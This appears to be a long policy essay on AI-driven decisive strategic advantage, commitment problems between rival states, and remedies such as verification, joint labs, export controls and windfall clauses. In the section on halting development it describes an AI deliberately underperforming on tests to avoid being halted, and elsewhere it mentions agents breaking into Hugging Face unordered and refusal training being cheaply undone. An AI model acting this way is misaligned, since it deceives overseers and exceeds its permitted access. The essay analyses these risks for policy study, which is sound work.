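A state that had promised its rival a tenth of all future resources could change its mind after winning, and if it held a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could make it keep the promise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means a technological or other lead large enough for complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also requires the lead to last indefinitely. This matters because a state that expects its rivals to catch up has some reason to keep its word to them, which a permanent lead would remove.

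### Whether AI could produce such an advantage

To dominate a nuclear-armed country, a leader would have to be almost certain of escaping retaliation. Suppose the rival could fire back 300 warheads and the leader had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. On average three would still land, and the chance that none did would be only about 5 percent. Even with a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each warhead, the leader would run a 3 percent risk of losing at least one city.

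AI could provide such a lead mainly because it helps to build better AI. Patell and Guest note that this could turn a small lead into a much larger one. American models are about seven months ahead of China's, by the estimate in the previous section. If AI made American research ten times as fast, the United States would make almost six years of progress, at today's pace, in the seven months before China reached the same point. It might use this progress to design new weapons, disable an enemy's forces with cyberattacks or run very effective influence campaigns. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of the work on its successors, which suggests that this feedback has started but doesn't show how much it has sped up the work.

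Bottlenecks would reduce the lead, because training a model takes scarce chips and a new weapon needs factories and tests. If these held the speed-up to a factor of two, the same seven months would bring only 14 months of progress. The leader's secrets can also leak to rivals. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) cites the US monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. Soviet spies inside the American project helped end the monopoly, and while it lasted it did not stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments across eastern Europe.

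In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon says he thinks nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, because an attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. He also thinks that even a country with a far larger economy could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. In the same collection, Karl Mueller adds that because leaders act on what they believe, fear of a decisive advantage could start a war even if the advantage were impossible.

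Fearon's argument seems strong for the large nuclear powers, but it doesn't cover countries without nuclear weapons, or citizens facing their own government. A government that had replaced its officials and soldiers with AI could have a decisive advantage over its citizens while remaining vulnerable to other countries. Companies are in a weaker position than governments, because courts can enforce companies' promises as long as the state is stronger than they are.

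### Why a fast shift in power defeats deals

War destroys resources, so two rational states should always be able to agree on a division that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fail to. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot commit itself to keeping today's terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power must be to cause a war.

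Call the side that is getting stronger side 1 and the other side 2. *B* is the value today of everything they have to divide, now and later. *M*₁ and *M*₂ are what each could secure by force, and δ is the value of next period's income relative to this period's. Side 2 will fight now if

δ*M*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

The left side measures how much power shifts towards side 1 in one period. The right side is the surplus, meaning what the two sides save by not fighting. A deal fails when the shift is bigger than the surplus.

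The reason is that side 1 can hand over everything available today, but its credible promises about later periods are limited. It would break any promise that left it with less than it could then win by force, so it can credibly offer only what remains after keeping that much.

In Powell's model, the two sides divide the same amount in every period, but with AI most of the value may lie in the future. Suppose a controller and a rival government have 10 units to divide this year and a total of 100 over all later years, and value present and future units equally. A fight destroys a fifth of the units not yet divided, and the winner takes the rest. If they fight this year, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 44 units, half of the 88 that would be left. Avoiding the fight saves the other 22 units, which are the surplus from a bargain.

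| Controller's position next year | What it could then win by force | Most it can credibly promise the rival | Does the rival fight now, for 44? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent chance of winning | 40 | 70 | No |
| 70 percent chance | 56 | 54 | No |
| 95 percent chance | 76 | 34 | Yes |
| Decisive advantage | 100 | 10 | Yes |

In the third row, the controller can offer all of this year's 10 units but only 24 of the later 100. The shift is 76 minus 44, or 32, which is more than the surplus of 22. In the last row, the controller is certain to win and destroys nothing, so no promise about later years is credible.

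Both sides would prefer an even split of 55 each to a fight. They fail to reach it even though neither has any secrets, so better information would not help. If fighting destroys a share *d* of everything, and both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present, Powell's condition becomes

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the rise in side 1's chance of winning. When *d* is a fifth, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause a war.

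Powell (2004) found the same mechanism in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of coups and revolutions and in models of civil war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to a state close to building superintelligence and finds a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack.

Powell's condition shows when the declining side will fight, but a peaceful outcome can still leave that side with almost nothing. If a public with little power to resist could expect only 5 units from a revolt, this year's 10 units would be more than enough to prevent one. The controller would not have to promise anything for later years, and the public would have no share left once the controller gained its advantage.

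### The power to stop

People who cannot fight may still be able to stop the controller from becoming stronger. Mohseni's Proposition 5 divides the bargain with AI, or with the people who control it, into two periods. After the first, humans can halt development and keep their existing terms. If they let development continue, the two sides bargain again when the controller is more capable, depends less on humans and would hurt them more in a conflict.

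Suppose halting development would leave the public with 30 and the controller with 40. Continuing would produce 200, of which the controller could keep 190. The public would halt development rather than accept 10, although both sides would be better off if the public got 60 and the controller got 140. If the controller could bind itself in the first period to giving the public 60, development would continue. Mohseni proves that with such a binding promise, humans halt only when continuing could not benefit both sides.

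The promise must bind someone who may later be able to outthink its enforcers, and the public must obtain it before losing the ability to halt the work. Halting the work requires a government or another body that is able and willing to shut down the relevant data centres.

It also has to know when to act. In Mohseni's Proposition 6, an AI expects humans to halt it if they find out how capable it is. If continuing is worth 100 to it, and tests would expose deliberate underperformance 30 percent of the time, it will hide its abilities whenever the loss from hiding them is less than 70. Even an AI with good intentions may do this. A company that expected a forced halt would have a similar reason to understate its progress. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to act on capability alone.

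### Making a broken promise expensive

A controller could try to reassure others by accepting a penalty for breaking its promise. In the simplest of Patell and Guest's models, the promise holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. In the example above, a controller with a decisive advantage that had promised away half of the later 100 units would gain 50 by breaking its promise, so the penalty would have to be at least 50.

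Damage to its reputation is unlikely to hurt the state that much, because once it dominates all others it hardly needs their trust. Spending money in advance to show good faith does not work either. An aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from not being attacked early, so it would pay the same amount and wait. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change. The president who made the promise might be replaced by a more aggressive one, or might become more aggressive once domination was within reach.

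Under escrow, a third party would hold assets that the controller would forfeit if it cheated. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But in an economy transformed by AI, the chips might soon be worth little compared with the gains from cheating. The United States might also capture the chips while attacking its rival, although doing both at once would be harder than attacking the rival alone.

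An automatic penalty leaves less room for bargaining after a violation. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a "snapback" rule, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. The rule could restore the sanctions automatically, but enforcing them still depended on powerful states.

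Smaller steps may be enough if rivals are unsure about the danger. Suppose China saw a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage was possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then use it against China. The combined risk is 15 percent. If China would attack only to avoid a risk above 10 percent, reassurance that cut the 60 percent figure to 30 percent would lower the combined risk to 7.5 percent and prevent a war. Patell and Guest are therefore more hopeful about realistic cases than about the extreme one. But such reassurance only makes an attack less likely and does not give China a share of anything.

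### Growing in balanced steps

Forethought proposes that rivals grow in proportion, each ready to retaliate if the other gets ahead. This turns one huge promise into many small ones. It works only if each side can see what the other has, neither can win with a single move, and both value future cooperation more than a quick gain.

Slow growth alone would prevent a war but would not preserve the balance. If fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake, raising one side's chance of winning from 50 to 95 percent in one step would cause a war, but raising it in three steps of 15 points would not. The weaker side would accept each step and end up with very little. To preserve the balance, the two sides therefore have to grow at the same rate.

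Powell also describes a model by Fearon in which states bargain over territory that itself provides military power. They avoid war as long as each small concession changes the balance only slightly. Peace can fail when the next concession is a place such as a mountain pass, whose loss would make an attack much easier. An AI system that could locate every enemy submarine would have a similar effect, even if the two sides had carefully matched their growth until then.

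Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union shows that verification can reveal a violation while there is still time to respond. The first SALT agreements, signed in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of the same year limited defences against missiles so that both countries would remain vulnerable to retaliation. Each country checked on the other with its own satellites, and regular on-site inspections of long-range forces came only with the START treaty of 1991. In 1983 American satellites found a large, unfinished Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet government admitted the violation six years later. The United States had plenty of time to respond because such a radar takes years to build.

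Satellite images showed missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. SALT did not limit the number of warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union both fitted several to a single missile. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice. By then Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been and could do little about it.

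AI would be much harder to inspect. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether its chips are training a medical model or a cyberweapon. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors could separate civilian from military uses only by examining a country's economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry recognisable marks or run on distinct hardware. This might help inspectors count AI weapons, but it would be less useful for controlling a civilian research model that could design new ones.

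According to Patell and Guest, inspectors would have to confirm both that the known AI systems were harmless and that there were no secret ones. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking most of a country's AI chips. Inspectors would also have to check the known systems more than once, because anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

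### Renegotiating at fixed dates

Under a short agreement, each side promises less, but whichever side is growing stronger benefits when it expires. In the earlier example, a controller with a 95 percent chance of winning a fight next year would leave its rival at most 24 of the later 100 units, so a short agreement would only postpone the rival's loss.

Renegotiation works when the balance of power is roughly stable and the parties are mainly unsure about what they are dividing, but it works poorly when they are mainly unsure about who will be stronger.

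### AI systems that bind their own builders

Leaders may lose the nerve to retaliate as they promised, or change their minds about promised restraint. Forethought suggests giving AI systems the authority to carry out a pact's terms, even against the wishes of the state that built them. One such system would retaliate automatically if the other side cheated, with a response scaled to the offence. Another would damage its own country's assets if that country cheated.

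Patell and Guest examine a related idea, the active shield, a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. The shield would have to reliably detect attacks even though its owner might fake one to unlock it and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. A simpler rule, such as disabling a missile that crosses a certain border, would be easier to check because it depends only on the missile's location. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks, but these stop unauthorised individuals from using them and do not restrain the state itself.

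Any of these devices is useless if its owner can build another arsenal without it. The owner could also use a restricted AI to help design an unrestricted successor. To prevent this, the restricted AI would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same restrictions. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably, let alone pass the refusal on through several generations. If this worked, mistakes in the original terms would be very hard to correct.

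Self-binding still requires verification, since rivals would need to inspect the enforcement system as closely as the weapons. But it makes cheating harder to organise, because a leader could not break the agreement simply by giving an order.

### A jointly built enforcer

The two powers could instead build a separate force strong enough to punish either of them. Forethought imagines an impartial military run by AI systems that the United States and China would design together. In the past, whoever captured such a force would have ruled the world, but Forethought hopes that AI systems could be tamper-proof and easy for both sides to check.

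The closest historical attempt, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed over the order of events. The United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, but would give up its bombs only after inspections and controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side was asked to trust the other when it would be most exposed.

Mohseni points out that an AI enforcer must either care about the people it protects or have built-in limits. Its designers might make a mistake, but if either power could overrule the enforcer to correct it, that power could also break the agreement. Every other country would be subject to the same enforcer without having helped write its instructions.

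### Building the most capable AI together

Rivals might avoid the problem if neither ever gained an exclusive lead. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) observe that a model is software and costs almost nothing to copy, so a leader could let its rival catch up at once. But a promise to share every new model is not credible, because the leader could keep its best one secret and hand over a weaker version.

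Their answer is a joint laboratory that would always be the best in the world. It would merge leading American and Chinese companies, hire the top researchers from both countries and receive both governments' AI investment. Each country would get its own version of every model. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running the models about equally, because a country that could run 10,000 times as many copies of a model would still dominate.

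Goldstein and Salib prefer a joint laboratory to disarmament because a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, whereas one that gives up advanced AI also loses its civilian benefits. With a joint laboratory, both countries would keep those benefits and neither would need to launch a preventive attack.

The laboratory reduces the temptation to cheat but does not end it. Either country could take the shared model home and improve it in secret, with a much better starting point than it would have had alone, so each would still have to track the other's chips and researchers. Forethought cites the European Union, whose members merged functions partly to make war between them less thinkable. They did this over decades, under treaties that courts could interpret.

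A joint laboratory would at least give two governments a say in how to build AI, which a division of resources would not. It could also give them a shared monopoly over everyone else.

### What has to come first

A controller that already had a decisive advantage would have no selfish reason to accept any of these arrangements. The table gives the last moment at which bargaining could still produce each one.

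| Remedy | Last moment to set it up |
|---|---|
| Verification | Before either side relies on any promise it cannot check |
| Balanced growth | While neither side could win with a single move |
| Renegotiation | While the sides are roughly equal, and again at each renewal |
| Escrow and self-binding systems | Before the leader could seize the assets or replace the systems |
| Joint enforcer | Before either side could defeat it or do without the other's consent |
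| Joint development | Before one side has a private lead it would have to give up |

Verification is the most urgent remedy because the others depend on it, and it may also take the longest. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one promising approach, building the limits into AI chips, could take several years to develop. Negotiators could start with cruder checks, such as counting chips and inspecting large data centres. These would not catch everything, but they might make a secret project slower and riskier.

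### Sharing by choice

Someone who already held a decisive advantage might still share power for moral reasons. Forethought argues that a person who is unsure which values are right should prefer a future with several value systems to one that relies entirely on their own. Patell and Guest think a dominant country might also care about being admired rather than feared.

Mohseni separates exchange, in which the stronger party pays for something it needs, from care, in which it gives because it values the weaker party's welfare. If a controller with a decisive advantage shared power, that would be care. The recipients would have nothing to withhold and no way to hurt the controller, so the arrangement would lack mutual guarantees and would not be a pact in O'Donnell and Schmitter's sense. It would be a gift that the controller or a successor could take back.

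Some transfers of power are harder to reverse than others. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan pushed his often reluctant subjects towards parliamentary democracy, and the country elected its first National Assembly in 2008. The new constitution lets parliament and voters force a king to abdicate. An AI controller could similarly give other countries their own chips, models and defences, or give a legislature control of the systems that guard it. The controller would then no longer have a decisive advantage, so any later bargain with those countries or that legislature could be a real pact.

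## Rival AI powers and foreign pressure

No country has a decisive advantage in AI yet, so other countries can still influence the ones that lead. Foreign pressure gives a controller more to lose by refusing to share power, even if the country applying the pressure accepts no limits itself. In a balance of power, by contrast, rivals of similar strength each accept limits because the others do. Pressure can upset this balance by weakening one rival, which gives the stronger side less reason to make a deal.

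Foreign governments have helped end dictatorships by withdrawing support, imposing sanctions or setting conditions for joining an alliance. In 1986 an American senator close to President Reagan told Ferdinand Marcos that he should "cut and cut cleanly", and Marcos left the Philippines within a day. The same year, the US Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa and listed the conditions for lifting them, including the release of Nelson Mandela. President George H. W. Bush lifted the sanctions in 1991 after judging that South Africa had met the conditions. In 1997 the European Union refused to open membership talks with Slovakia because it did not consider the country democratic enough. Voters replaced the government a year later, and Slovakia joined in 2004.

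Domestic opposition mattered in all three countries. Cuba's government has outlasted decades of American sanctions, but the South African and Slovak governments at least knew what they could do to end the foreign pressure.

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some Chinese companies responded by using chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. On 16 November 2026, as Trump set out for a summit with Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

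The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give companies from China and 21 other countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

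The rule's stated aim is to "undermine the ability" of companies from rival countries to train advanced AI (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A rival normally concedes more when it would get less without a deal, but only if someone offers it a deal. The United States has not publicly offered to lift the controls in exchange for China sharing power over AI.

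The controls may also become less effective. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the best chips it could buy with a licence, while it built its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions will only push their companies towards self-sufficiency. Both views could be right, in which case the controls hold China back now but leave Washington with less to bargain with later.

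China can apply pressure too. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Within weeks it suspended the controls for a year, and the United States suspended some of its own export rules. Each country had enough leverage to make the other back down, but the result was more trade, not shared control of AI.

The controls have so far had a clearer effect on third countries. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This is a concession of information, but from a country that hosts AI computing rather than one that leads in AI.

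### Access to the European market

Foreign developers must follow the EU's AI Act to sell in Europe. Those with the most powerful models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue, which would be about $2.4 billion for Anthropic at its October 2026 revenue rate. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market.

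This gives Europe a veto only over what companies sell there. The Act does not stop a company from training a dangerous model elsewhere, and it exempts AI that governments use only for military purposes. Companies can also withhold products from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its new Llama models, blaming unpredictable regulation. A developer has a commercial reason to comply only while its European earnings exceed the cost of compliance. If its best model became more valuable for its own research than as a product, the threat of losing European customers would be weak.

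The US government may also defend its companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. Europe depends on American chips, so it would take a considerable risk if it used access to its market to demand a say in how American companies develop AI.

### Threats to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival dominate the world. The great power could start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A state that expects sabotage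 has less to gain from trying to dominate.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a weaker state might risk an attack because it hopes to keep the conflict limited and would have to act before the project succeeded. They add that better security would make it harder for rivals to keep up by stealing the leader's research, but would also give them more reason to attack. Moving the whole project to one secure site also makes it easier to destroy in a single strike.

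Critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that sabotage could deter as reliably as nuclear weapons do. A missile launch is obvious, but a government might not notice when a rival's AI project became dangerous. Sabotage might only delay a project that kept copies of its models in several places. Bombing a data centre could also start a war.

Sabotage can deter a project without working every time. If a project costs 50 and would be worth 100, it becomes a bad investment once sabotage has more than a 50 percent chance of stopping it. The more serious difficulty is telling sabotage from an accident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. A similar break-in at a Chinese data centre might look like an American attack.

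Threats of sabotage, too, are meant to make a controller stop, rather than share. They could still lead to sharing if the controller offered a rival part of the benefits, or a role in the project, in return for not sabotaging it. Only a few states have the cyber or military forces to get such an offer.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a more peaceful bargain. In its model, one country leads in AI, but a laggard could still overtake it. Ordinary discoveries bring benefits in every period, and each has some chance of being transformative AI. The first country to reach transformative AI makes a lasting gain, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both countries.

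Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both can go back to racing. While the pact holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for the research, and both face fewer accidents.

The table shows one of their examples, in which the stakes are high.

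| Discoveries the laggard is behind | Would the laggard keep the pact? | Would the leader keep the pact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Pact |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a leader three discoveries ahead is safe enough to keep its knowledge to itself. The pact can work across a wider range of gaps under other parameter values, but lower stakes do not always help. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 units per period to 1, the pact fails at every gap because the leader has less to fear from a race.

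If ordinary AI has little value, a country that is far enough behind will stop racing, with or without a pact. If its value is moderate and the stakes are high, a pact may require a gap between the countries that is neither too small nor too large. If ordinary AI is valuable enough, both countries keep racing whatever the gap.

The leader could offer money instead of technology, but its lead would then grow with each discovery. Eventually the laggard would be too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal. Sharing technology reduces this commitment problem because the laggard stays close enough to start racing again. For some parameter values, the pact works even if the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is secretly doing research.

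Stafford and Trager compare their pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other countries objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, and won a right to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Alliances also discouraged some countries from building a bomb. Some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

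The pact gives the laggard much less power than it may seem to. The laggard gets a few years of useful technology in exchange for its future leverage. The leader keeps the final discovery, and the laggard has no say in how the leader uses it. By then the laggard can no longer threaten to win the race.

### When rivals prefer to race

Two countries might also slow down without exchanging anything. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, ask when this would happen. The winner of the race gets *A* and the loser gets *B*. If one country races while the other is cautious, the cautious one wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either races, both bear a cost *c* for the extra danger. Racing against a cautious rival pays if

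(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, so the left side is 24. The table compares a small danger with a large one.

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 10 | Payoffs if *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| One races | 74 for the racer, 26 for the other | 44 for the racer, −4 for the other |
| Both race | 50 each | 20 each |

When the danger reduces payoffs by 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so they end up with 50 each instead of the 60 they would get if both were cautious. When the danger reduces payoffs by 40, neither wants to race against a cautious rival, but each would race if it expected the other to. In that case, a country should be cautious only if it sees at least a 60 percent chance that its rival will be too.

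Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence resembles the case where the danger is large. They start from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, racing could provoke a war. Losing control of a system that can defeat armies would be a catastrophe, and the few people who did control it might overthrow their own government. States should therefore prefer joint restraint.

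In the paper's illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (The paper's printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but its argument only works with the values in this order.) A country should hold back even if it sees only a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the country would need to see an even chance. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

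A confident leader might well value racing alone that highly. Katzke and Futerman themselves imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If that government cares only about national survival, it will build superintelligence. To change that decision, an agreement would have to cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, which would require some form of verification.

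Sharing the prize could also make restraint easier, although Abraham and colleagues do not propose it. If the winner in the table gave the loser 24 of its 100 units, the difference between winning and losing would fall from 80 to 32. A country that raced against a cautious rival would then gain only 9.6, less than the small danger of 10. But the loser would have to trust the winner to hand over the 24 units.

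When the two countries choose repeatedly whether to race, Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier if artificial general intelligence seems far off and cautious development is profitable in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to race if the other does, provided it can detect racing. These later rewards and punishments matter much less if both countries expect a breakthrough soon.

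### How close the rivals are

America has an estimated seven-month lead over China, but nobody knows how many of Stafford and Trager's discoveries that lead represents. Test scores are no easier to convert into discoveries. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index that the research company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. SiliconANGLE reported that month that the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. Companies also have models they have not released, so the real gap may be larger or smaller than it appears from these scores.

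Google, Meta and xAI also develop frontier models in the United States. A pact between the two governments would therefore have to bind at least five American companies and several Chinese ones, and any of them might gain by breaking it.

The three Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Other countries therefore get access without bargaining for it, and the developers cannot take it back. These countries still need chips to run the models, and they have no say in what the developers build next.

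If American export controls work as intended, they will widen the gap. In Stafford and Trager's example, pushing a laggard from two discoveries behind to three would end the leader's interest in a pact.

### What the United States and China have agreed

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

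The incident channel could help keep the US or China from mistaking a break-in by AI agents for sabotage. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. The investor Stephen Wu adds that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

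Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes him as saying this covered "any military decisions" and then only major operations, which would leave out many decisions. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

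Trump also said that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that, at the same gathering of Pacific leaders, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

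These agreements give each country information about incidents and a promise of military restraint, but no veto over the other's AI projects. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead made him more willing to allow talks. Chan also thought a grand bargain or an arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader with a large advantage has little reason to offer such a deal.

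### Who gets a share

Rivals can also keep the peace by dividing control among themselves. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands outside Europe without consulting the people who lived there. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began as an American and Soviet effort to keep nuclear weapons away from everyone else. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons, which they still have, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The United States and China might likewise find it easier to agree to limit other countries' AI than their own.

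Other countries have more leverage when two rival powers both want their support. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan dam in 1956, the Soviet Union later helped pay for it. Today the United States needs Malaysia's help to enforce its chip rules, and Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, in July 2026. These countries could seek better terms from either side, probably cheaper chips and models rather than a vote on what the leaders build. They would lose much of this leverage if Washington and Beijing agreed on common terms for sharing AI.

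Citizens of the rival powers may gain even less. Governments at war have sometimes extended the vote to people they needed as soldiers and workers, but AI would reduce that need. Katzke and Futerman warn that a race would also encourage governments to develop AI quickly and in secret, without public input.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 shows that a deal between rival blocs can occasionally help citizens. The Soviet bloc wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders and accepted human rights commitments in the same document. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague then demanded that their governments keep those commitments. The governments imprisoned many of them, but Western diplomats could raise their cases at later meetings. An AI agreement could similarly limit governments' use of AI to watch or suppress their own citizens. However, the United States and China would both have to accept these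 limits, and neither has much reason to demand them of the other.

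## Equity stakes and windfall clauses

Outsiders who cannot force a controller to share power can still try to make sharing less of a sacrifice. Wealth is the obvious thing to bargain with. The controllers of an AI company might keep their shares in exchange for accepting outside limits on how they run it, which would transfer some of their power. Or they might give the public some of their shares or profits in exchange for being left alone, but that would transfer only wealth.

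Japan's regional lords lost their power but kept their wealth. In 1871 the central government abolished their domains, along with their armies and their right to tax. It gave each lord an income equal to a tenth of the domain's former revenue and took over the domain's debts. The lords had little choice, because the government had troops ready in Tokyo, but the payments also gave them less reason to resist. Hardly any did. In 1876 the government replaced these incomes, and those of the lords' samurai, with bonds, and inflation soon reduced what the bonds could buy. Most former lords stayed rich, but many samurai became poor, and the government defeated those who rebelled in 1877.

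Anthropic's founders could give up either some control or some equity. Their stake of about 10 percent was worth about $150 billion at the valuation of the company's November share sale. They could keep all of it and let an outside body veto dangerous releases. Alternatively, every shareholder could give up 5 percent of their shares. The public would get shares worth $75 billion, of which the founders would contribute only $7.5 billion and other shareholders the rest. The founders would avoid the outside veto, and their special class of shares would still carry 50.1 percent of general votes.

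### Profits and votes

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on profits (a cash-flow right) and a say in decisions (a control right). Companies can separate the two, as Anthropic has. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) gives the example of three classes of shares with equal claims on profits but 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Part of profits | Part of votes |
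|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 | 90% | 31.1% |
| B | 99 | 10 | 9.9% | 34.3% |
| C | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 34.6% |

The holder of the single Class C share would have a blocking minority on decisions that require a two-thirds majority, meaning enough votes to stop them but not to pass them. The Class A holders would get 90 percent of the profits but could not block these decisions on their own. The size of a public stake is therefore a poor guide to the power that comes with it.

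### A promise to share a windfall

A windfall clause is a company's binding promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits from AI. It gives the public money but no votes. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests treating yearly profits as a windfall once they reach about 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Small payments would start at 0.1 percent.

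Their illustrative rates work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket. The last column shows what a company would owe if its profits equalled 2 percent of world product.

| Profits, as a share of world product | Rate | Owed on profits of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% of world product |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.2% of world product |
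| Above 10% | 50% | 0 |

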